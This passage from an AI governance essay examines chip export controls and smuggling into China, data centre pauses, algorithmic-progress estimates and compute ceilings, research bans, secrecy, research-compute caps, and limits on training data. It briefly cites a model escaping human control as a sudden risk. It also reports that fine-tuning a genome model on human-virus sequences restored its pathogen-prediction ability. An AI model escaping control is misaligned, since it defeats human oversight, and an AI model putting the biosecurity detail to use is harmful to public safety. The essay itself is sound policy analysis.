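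The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China who sell illegally imported chips by the number of chips each might sell, which gives about 700,000. Selling these chips inside China is legal, so dealers advertise and journalists can find them. The final estimate combines the two methods. Its range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because investigators may detect anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of smuggling. An earlier estimate by a ChinaTalk analyst is similar, at 452,000, but it is only weak confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the study behind that figure.

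Smuggling has grown as the controls have tightened. Epoch AI estimates that 159,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, and attributes part of the increase to tighter rules, which made smuggling more profitable. Some of the chips may have passed through Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

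Much less is known about renting. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Cloud companies don't publish the figure, and the author doesn't know of any that report it to the American government. The November rule may have closed off a source of compute that is smaller than smuggling or much larger.

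### The gap between Chinese and American models

Chinese models are roughly three to eight months behind American ones, according to Raschka's measurement and AI Futures Project's estimate. *US vs China*, an unsigned online dashboard, cites Stanford's AI Index for a performance gap of 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023. Percentage-point gaps are hard to interpret because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum score on a test.

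A gap of a few months may seem to show that the controls have failed. But when AI progresses quickly, even a large shortage of compute causes only a short delay. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. Suppose that a leading Chinese developer can train with a seventh of the compute of its American rival and uses equally good algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year, and the Chinese developer is behind by

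*log(7) / log(17.5) = 0.68 years*

or about eight months. This is at the upper end of the estimates. The calculation is rough, since a country's total compute doesn't determine its largest training run, but it suggests that a gap of several months is about what one would expect if the controls were working as a limit on chips. If progress speeds up, the gap in months will shrink even if China's share of the chips stays the same.

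#### The case for the controls

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and argues that they should be tighter. It attributes China's small lag to talented researchers, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation attacks, in which Chinese companies use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. It adds that executives at leading Chinese laboratories name scarce compute as a main constraint. According to the paper, the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped the chip smuggling, chip rental and distillation attacks.

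Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. By the same calculation as above, that advantage would produce a lead of only ten months. A lead of up to two years would therefore require more than a shortage of chips. Stopping distillation might provide some of the additional lead. Anthropic also argues that developers with less compute run fewer experiments and so discover fewer new algorithms, an effect the calculation leaves out.

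#### The case against them

Critics think the controls help China build its own chip industry. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials came to a similar view in 2025 and hoped H200 sales would slow China's move to its own chips. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling chips to China, and Anthropic has an interest in holding back Chinese competitors.

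Huawei's production figures support Anthropic on this point, at least up to 2028. China has been subsidising its chip industry since before 2022, so the controls can't be the only reason for China's effort to build its own chips. The controls might still leave China with a stronger industry in the 2030s than it would have built otherwise, but nobody can test this yet.

The other criticism is that Chinese developers have learned to use compute more efficiently because it is scarce. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points to DeepSeek, which trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s and put great effort into saving compute. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives examples from inference, such as processing many users' requests together in large batches. However, it also reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's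 next model.

It is hard to say how much of this efficiency the controls caused. American companies are also short of chips and have the same reason to use them efficiently. Some Chinese developers may also have used more or better hardware than they admit. Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. But if scarcity does produce better methods, and developers publish them as DeepSeek did, a limit on one country's chips could improve algorithms worldwide.

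### Pauses on building data centres

Americans who oppose new data centres mostly worry about electricity bills, water and noise. By March 2026, lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced bills to pause construction, but no state had passed one, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). New York became the first state to act when its legislature passed a one-year pause in June on permits for data centres expected to draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed a narrower order on 14 July, pausing state environmental permits for new hyperscale (very large) data centres for up to a year. She said the state would use the time to write rules to protect electricity customers, the grid and the environment.

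The following figures from *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) show that New York is a small part of the industry.

| State | Operating capacity (megawatts) | Planned capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 17,378 | 36,406 |
| Texas | 7,036 | 98,633 |
| New York | 205 | 9,797 |

The order therefore affects at most 7 percent of the capacity that developers plan in these three states. A pause in Virginia would matter much more, and in October a state senator there proposed a three-year pause. Oregon's governor has asked the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium.

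Most of the pauses are local. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to stop new construction. More than 30 local governments in North Carolina have done so since February, for periods of several months to a year. *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026) reports that in one week of September, eight more places around the country approved pauses, and Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban. Memphis, a hub for data-centre construction, considered a one-year moratorium but chose a shorter pause.

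Local restrictions on data centres are vulnerable to legal challenge. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) predicts that courts would strike down almost any permanent ban as an illegal exclusion of a lawful business, which is why local governments prefer temporary pauses. Hood County in Texas rejected a pause after a state senator threatened legal action. Developers have sued elsewhere, and several local governments have since withdrawn or replaced their pauses.

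In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill with a different purpose, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House in June. The bills' stated aim, quoted in Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*, is to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The moratorium would cover the whole country, so developers couldn't avoid it by choosing another state, but they could still build abroad.

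#### Whether projects stopped or moved

Nobody seems to have counted how many projects the pauses ended and how many moved elsewhere. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina expect projects to move, perhaps to Virginia or overseas. "If we don't build this infrastructure here, it gets built somewhere else," they wrote, in an article quoted by Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. Local business leaders agree, but both groups want the data centres and so have a reason to make this argument. Spending forecasts don't suggest a national slowdown. Getlen cites a projection that the five largest builders will spend over $600 billion on infrastructure in 2026, 36 percent more than in 2025. Goldman Sachs now expects their spending to reach as much as $1.1 trillion in 2027.

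Moving takes time, so local pauses may still delay some capacity by months. They could do more if enough places adopted them at once, because developers need sites with a lot of electricity, which aren't available everywhere. But a pause on new buildings doesn't limit existing ones. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as the previous generation, so an owner who replaced old chips could add much more compute without a larger power supply. If factories kept making chips faster than developers could find places to install them, the unused chips would become an overhang.

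### Lessons for a worldwide limit

The best evidence that a limit on hardware can work comes from export controls on chipmaking equipment. Despite strong state support, a large budget and years of effort, China makes only a small share of the world's AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, attributes this to the small number of suppliers. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

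The January 2026 conditions also show that a government is willing to impose detailed checks on chip sales for ordinary commercial and security reasons. Astral Codex Ten says they already go a substantial part of the way towards Plan A, AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint American and Chinese system of chip regulation. The government's willingness to impose such checks doesn't show that they work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume someone can verify how buyers use chips, detect diversion through third countries and prevent equivalent access through the cloud, but don't provide any of these abilities.

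A quota on chip production would avoid some of the problems of partial coverage. Chips that one country couldn't buy would still go to another, and some would be smuggled or rented across borders, but none of this would add to the total. Smuggling would therefore matter mainly to rules about who may use the chips and for what. However, scarcity would make chips more valuable, and the growth of smuggling in 2025 suggests that more people would then try to divert them.

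The quota would need China's consent. Even while the United States and its allies withhold their best equipment, Huawei is expected to make enough chips in 2026 to do, on paper, all the computation for Grok 4's training in about three weeks. Belfield suggests rewarding countries that accept common rules with access to advanced chips. That offer is attractive to a country with no chip industry but may be less so to China, which left 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong partly because it wants its companies to use domestic chips. China has also answered American restrictions by cutting off rare earth minerals and magnets, and it has promised countermeasures against the November rule.

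Even if every country took part, they would have to keep the limit in place for years. But the United States restricted the H20 chip and allowed it again within three months, and it abandoned the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip controls also cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained.

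## Limits on algorithmic progress

Because algorithms keep improving, a government that wants to hold AI capability steady has to keep lowering its ceiling on training compute or slow algorithmic research. Slowing research could mean restricting what people study, what they publish or how much compute they use for experiments. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, though their draft treaty would ban some AI research.

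### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used estimate of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, a factor of about 3 between 2012 and 2023. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the factor at about 6. Epoch AI's essay on software progress gives a guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025.

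These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The MIRI figure also includes post-training, which refines the model afterwards and produced the reasoning models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. By one estimate, the step to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though such models cost more to run. The MIRI figure also measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. A follower can often save compute by distilling a leader's model, which the leader couldn't do.

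The data are also poor. An estimate needs each model's training compute, release date and score on a lasting measure of capability, but companies often keep the compute secret and models soon reach the maximum score on the tests. The error bars in Epoch AI's collection of published estimates range from 1.1× to 300× a year. The method of Ho and colleagues also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one.

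Comparing two particular models avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies algorithmic progress by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay revised in February 2026, compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small model that matches it and costs $73 to train. The essay attributes a factor of 6 of that drop to cheaper hardware, which leaves roughly a hundredfold gain from better methods and data in seven years, or a factor of 1.9 a year.

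### How far the ceiling has to fall

If methods improve by a factor *r* each year, a run of *C* FLOP after *t* years is worth *C × r^t* of today's FLOP. To keep the most capable permitted model where it is, the ceiling has to shrink at the same rate:

*ceiling after t years = C / r^t*

The table applies this to a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the figure in the MIRI draft agreement.

| Yearly improvement | What a 10^24 FLOP run is worth after five years, in today's FLOP | Years until the ceiling must fall below 10^22 |
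|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 7.8 × 10^27 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 10^29 | 2.0 |
| 16-fold | 10^30 | 1.7 |

A legal run would match Grok 4's effective compute after about five and a half years at the 3-fold rate and after three and a half at the 6-fold rate. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because it applies a catch-up rate to five years in which nobody is allowed to train a larger model for others to catch up with.

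The threshold of 10^22 operations matters because 16 H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, can perform that many in about 18 days. A ceiling below that level would apply to machines that inspectors don't monitor. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the end point as one where a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model and governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

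Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, nearly two years' worth of progress. Regulators who lowered the ceiling by a factor of 3 each year would fall far behind after such an invention. Scher and colleagues worry about these jumps because steady progress at least gives warning that the limits are failing.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

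All of this assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate under a ceiling, and they might not. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the step from the older LSTM design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for better data and other changes they couldn't test, the total stayed below 100.

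Most of the missing gain seems to depend on the size of the training run. For both designs, the reducible part of the prediction error falls as a power of compute, *C^(−α)* for the LSTM and *C^(−β)* for the Transformer, and *β* is larger. The factor by which the Transformer saves compute is then

*f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β)*

where *C* is the compute the LSTM would need. If *α* were three quarters of *β*, for example, the saving would roughly triple with every hundredfold increase in *C*. In the experiments, it grew from 7.9-fold at a high prediction error to 29-fold at a lower one. (The factors of 6.3 and 26 that Epoch AI quotes come from an earlier version of the paper.)

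Gundlach and colleagues extend these lines to the training runs of 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, which corrected how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Together these two changes make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

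If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using two inventions at ever larger scale, and that part would end once a law stopped training runs from growing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that other improvements to the learning algorithm have added perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018, or 30 percent a year. At that rate, a 10^24 FLOP run in five years would match only a 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP run today, and the ceiling could stay above 10^22 FLOP for more than 17 years. This estimate is too optimistic because it leaves out better data. At nanochat's rate, which includes better data, the ceiling would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP in seven years.

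The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the conclusions extrapolate to runs at least ten thousand times larger. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might have scaled better if anyone had tuned them as thoroughly as Transformers. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. A ceiling would therefore probably slow the measured rate of algorithmic progress, but regulators couldn't count on a rate as low as 30 percent a year.

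### What past inventions needed

Researchers also need compute to make discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the total operations in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. About half would have been possible if researchers had been limited to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. A quarter needed hardly any operations, because they compute the same mathematical result more efficiently and can be tested without training a whole model.

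The MIRI draft would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

But his count gives every innovation equal weight, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains to two, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could now do in a little over a day. Finding the Chinchilla rule took much more compute because researchers had to train many large models. The rule it replaced was wrong partly because it was based on experiments with small models. A law that kept everyone's experiments small might have delayed the correction for years.

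Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training and everything that closed companies don't publish. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and those that need substantial compute will use a median of 10^24 FLOP. Limits at that level could slow algorithmic progress, and they would still be well below what the leading companies use.

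### Experiments or researchers

How much a chip limit slows algorithmic progress depends on which is scarcer, compute for experiments or people and AI systems with good ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecast that only compute matters. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever innovations would never have happened if computing had stayed expensive. The commenter says that published papers present a neat account of an insight and omit the trial and error that produced it.

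*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues, by contrast, that some advances work at any scale, so even the strictest hardware controls wouldn't stop language models from improving. It cites DeepSeek-V3 as a strong model built with restricted hardware. But V3 is limited evidence of what would happen under a severe cap, because DeepSeek trained it with about three times the compute that the MIRI ceiling would allow.

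The dispute matters most for whether AI systems that do research could set off a software-driven intelligence explosion. The usual model of this feedback loop has a parameter for how effectively extra research effort improves software. If this parameter is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI notes that faster measured progress makes an explosion look more likely, while the dependence on large training runs makes it look less likely. It considers the net effect unclear.

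Because of this uncertainty, a government might want to limit AI labour as well as compute. AI Futures Project suggests capping the capability of the AI systems that companies use to automate AI research. The cap could rise over time. A company could sell customers a model above the cap but would have to use a weaker one for its own AI research.

### A ban on some research

The MIRI draft agreement deals with algorithms most directly. Besides research on better chips, it would restrict research on training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to develop. It would also restrict research into training a model across many scattered sites or evading the training thresholds.

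Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal unless it advanced general abilities. The ban could also cover approaches other than machine learning, including brain-inspired AI, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body, with a representative from each member country, would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled research under monitoring. Member countries would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. This list is meant to be broad enough to cover cases such as a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

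Each country would need an agency that stayed in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and set penalties severe enough to deter violations. It would also run a secure channel for people to report restricted discoveries they made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations whose projects were hard to tell apart from banned ones. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of secret research.

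#### Telling dangerous research from safe research

Officials would have to judge research by its effect, which they often can't know in advance. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, a method for making its models follow written principles, as safety research, but Gundlach and colleagues list it among the methods that make models more useful. A ban on all research that improves models might stop much of the work on making AI safe, but if regulators exempted whatever companies called safety research, companies would soon apply that label to much of their other work.

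Small-scale tests wouldn't reliably show which methods matter, because methods that work well at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment. The division might therefore approve a harmless-looking change that later proved as important as the Transformer. Sorting research into controlled and banned work at least lets officials watch doubtful projects before deciding whether to ban them. But they would still be relying on judgement, and the researchers who understood the work best would often want to continue it.

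#### Whether anyone could verify the ban

The number of people involved is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical to frontier development. By comparison, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A government that recruited many well-known researchers for a secret programme would have trouble hiding their absence.

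*The Closing Window* describes several ways the ban could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part. A government might deny inspectors access to classified research even if it had nothing to hide, and its rivals couldn't then be sure it was complying. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, interviewing human researchers reveals much less. Barnett still thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

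Unemployed experts might also sell their skills. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that other governments wouldn't hire them for weapons programmes. Doing the same for AI researchers would cost more, given what companies now pay them.

### Secrecy and limits on publication

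A milder policy would let research continue but limit who learns the results. Journals could hold back sensitive papers, governments could attach conditions to grants, and companies could restrict their best methods to staff with security clearances. This would slow the spread of new algorithms more than their discovery.

#### Fission research

Nuclear physicists tried withholding research voluntarily before any government required it. Early in 1939, Leo Szilard asked colleagues in the United States and France not to publish whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its measurement that April, and the effort collapsed. In 1940, with Europe at war, American physicists set up a committee to review papers, and journals began to withhold work on fission.

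By then, German scientists had read the basic results and started their own programme, but the later secrecy may have slowed them. Enrico Fermi's group in New York withheld its finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, while the Germans judged graphite unsuitable and depended on scarce heavy water. The secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried fission papers and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

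Security clearances had mixed results. The Manhattan Project kept its work from the public for years, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist cleared to work at Los Alamos, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. AI would be harder to keep secret than fission was in 1940. The basic methods, including the Transformer, are already in textbooks, far more people understand them, and using a stolen algorithm may require no rare materials. Secrecy could still protect future advances of similar importance.

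#### American secrecy laws and free speech

After the war, the United States made nuclear secrecy permanent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone with no government connection. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case as moot. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether this rule violates the constitutional right to free speech.

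A similar rule for AI would be harder to defend, because thousands of students and engineers discuss training methods every day, while few people had a legitimate reason to describe the inside of a hydrogen bomb. A court might accept a narrow rule about a few dangerous techniques but reject one that covered efficiency research in general. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries start with funding and publication. Conditions on public funding would probably be easier to defend than limits on publication, because they don't forbid anyone to speak.

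The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a narrower precedent, lets American agencies put a secrecy order on a patent application, which bars the inventor from disclosing the invention and sometimes from using it. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for inventions related to cryptography. Export rules also treated encryption as a weapon until 1996, but strong encryption spread despite these controls.

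The Act shows that a democracy can suppress individual inventions for decades. But it works only when the inventor applies for a patent and waits for the reply. An AI researcher who posts a paper online gives the agency no chance to object, and a company that keeps its method as a trade secret does not need to apply. An AI version would require people to report discoveries before publishing them. The reporting channel in the MIRI draft would take such reports for restricted discoveries, but the penalties would have to make people use it.

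#### What secrecy does to rivals

If the leading companies keep their methods secret, followers have to repeat expensive experiments, which would slow them even more if chips were scarce. The leaders could go on using what they had discovered, so secrecy by itself slows the rest of the field and widens the leaders' advantage. It also makes it harder for outside researchers and foreign governments to tell how close the leaders are to building something dangerous, and a rival that fears the worst may speed up its own work. AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead require companies to publish their research.

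### Caps and taxes on research compute

A government could also slow algorithmic progress without judging anyone's ideas. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Felipe Calero, 2026) proposes limiting the compute that each AI company uses for research and development in a year. The limit would cover experiments, synthetic data and failed runs as well as final training runs. Because it applies to the use of machines, it avoids most of the free-speech problem.

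The proposal puts a hard cap on the research compute a company may use. Below the cap, a progressive tax makes each additional unit more expensive, though small users pay nothing. A separate ceiling on individual training runs serves as a backstop.

The ceiling on individual training runs is a necessary backstop because research compute budgets are so large. If OpenAI kept using about half of its compute for research, the chips it had at the end of 2025 could perform about 10^28 FLOP of research a year. If its annual research compute were capped at that level with no ceiling on individual runs, the company could put its entire allowance into one run twenty times the size of Grok 4's.

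Calero intends the cap for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a model that escapes human control, and the tax for harms that grow gradually. The tax lets the most valuable research continue and raises money, but it weakens as AI becomes more profitable and companies become willing to pay more. Calero would therefore let officials adjust both. A company could also earn a higher cap by getting a safety case approved, which is a documented argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress.

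#### Evasion

Companies already track their compute closely, and an auditor could check a company's declared research compute by subtracting inference from the total its chips performed. But a dishonest company could label research as inference. Even in an honest company, some uses are ambiguous, such as when a model's answers to questions become training data. Calero would count any computing that the company controls and that benefits its research. A company might also split into several firms, each with its own cap, unless the law treated related firms as one.

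Calero admits that limits on companies might not slow the whole field. Researchers elsewhere would keep publishing results that everyone could use. Barnett's list of innovations suggests that this gap is serious. Eight H100s can perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year, a hundred-thousandth of OpenAI's estimated research total. That is enough to repeat about half of the innovations he studied, so a tax that exempted small users would leave such research untaxed. Closing the gap would require a cap on the whole field's compute, which regulators would also have to ration among universities and start-ups.

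A cap that binds only the largest companies lets followers catch up, like any other limit on the frontier. A worldwide cap could make a training ceiling last much longer. If it slowed yearly algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, the ceiling would take more than 11 years, instead of 4.2, to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. Nobody knows how tight the cap would have to be for that.

### A breakthrough that needs little compute

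Caps on research compute would not prevent discoveries made on ordinary hardware. Scher and colleagues observe that people learn from far less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* predicts that AI will eventually move to a new approach that needs very little compute to reach human-level ability. Barnett considers such a shift speculative but almost impossible to reverse once it happens.

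The Transformer is a somewhat reassuring precedent. It took little compute to invent, but developers needed years of increasingly large training runs to get today's capabilities out of it. A ceiling on training compute would still work for a while against a similar discovery, but not against a method that took little compute both to discover and to use.

Only a research ban covers that case, and it is the hardest case for the ban's inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects but concede that a handful of people with common hardware might go unnoticed. They would offer whistleblowers protection and asylum, and they count on most researchers preferring a legal job to a secret one.

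## Limits on data

Limits on data are less developed than limits on compute or algorithms. None of the four proposals described above for capping training compute also caps the data that developers may use. Governments, courts and websites restrict some data to prevent biological attacks, protect copyright or serve other purposes, and any general slowing of AI is a side effect.

### Data in the draft treaties

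Miotti's treaty mentions data only in its definitions, for instance by counting a method that needs less data as an algorithmic improvement. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI lets its technical body refuse a training run above 10^22 FLOP if the developer doesn't give the body enough access to the training data. Inspectors are not allowed to take data away, because it could include medical records or trade secrets.

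The draft also counts data curation and data generation among the methods that need approval for such runs, so the technical body could forbid a new way of generating training data. *Article VIII*, a related draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict research that improves any of these methods. A developer could still use as much existing data as its compute allowed.

A cap on the amount of data would probably count tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly

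*C = 6 × N × D*

operations. Under the Chinchilla rule, compute goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter, so *N* = *D*/20 and *C* = 0.3 × *D*². The MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP then corresponds to about 1.8 trillion tokens. But Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on fresh text. Four passes would make a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP worthwhile, 16 times the ceiling. Inspectors would also have little chance of enforcing the cap, since 1.8 trillion tokens of text take up about 7 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive.

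### What counts as data

Early language models learned mostly from raw web text. According to Epoch AI, developers have since moved to heavily processed and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also license text from its owners. Google, for example, reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year.

Other data comes from people who write example answers or judge which of two answers is better. Surge AI, which sells training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion. Developers also buy or build reinforcement learning environments, where a model attempts tasks such as fixing a software bug and learns from automatic scores of its attempts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments.

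The essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that researchers should stop classifying everything except compute as algorithms. It says that reinforcement learning with checkable answers is one of the few recent algorithmic changes with a large effect, and that even this depends on the datasets. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but isn't sure the numbers support it, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still measured very fast progress.

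If the essay is right, a limit on data could slow AI considerably. But the limit would have to cover the data that companies now generate themselves or order from contractors, whereas most existing restrictions cover text that other people have published.

How well a restriction on data works depends on whether anyone can recall existing copies, whether synthetic data can replace what is withheld, and whether the restriction also stops people who are willing to break the law.

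| Restriction | Recall of existing copies | Replacement by generated data | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access to hazardous biological data | No | Partial, because laboratory measurements are hard to replace | Laboratories and databases in participating countries |
| Copyright and crawler blocks | No | Probably large | Mostly developers who obey the law |
| Bans on distillation and generated data | No | Not applicable, since the ban covers generated data | Companies under audit |
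| Deletion orders | Only the company's own copies | Probably large | Companies within a court's or regulator's reach |

### Hazardous biological data

The most detailed proposals concern data that could help an AI system design a dangerous virus. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent such misuse. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts biological data into five levels.

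| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below (the vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions) |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment |
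| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural strains |

Some evidence suggests that withholding such data works. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, which models genomes, was trained without data on viruses that infect complex organisms, and it predicted poorly how mutations affect human viruses. But some of the researchers behind the five levels then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human-infecting viruses, and it became better at modelling them and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Anyone with the model and the public sequences could do something similar.

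Bloomfield and colleagues focus on controlling new data before it becomes generally available. For data at the highest hazard levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computing centre instead of downloading the data, and only checked results could leave. Models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England, but they don't use this method for large AI training runs. Providers of less sensitive data could hide watermarks in it to trace leaks, plant fake records to detect intruders, and limit how much a user can download.

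Generated data is probably a poor substitute at the higher levels, which cover measurements of how a virus behaves in cells or animals. The framework assumes that models can't easily predict this behaviour from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the levels would need revision if this approach generalised. A government or a well-equipped laboratory could also make the measurements itself, so the controls would mainly stop people who can run a model but lack a virology laboratory.

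The controls could slow legitimate research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) discusses early 2020, when researchers needed to share data on the new virus quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but someone would have to make that decision within days.

Developers currently have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the levels, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that some frontier companies make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

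#### Filtering a language model's training text

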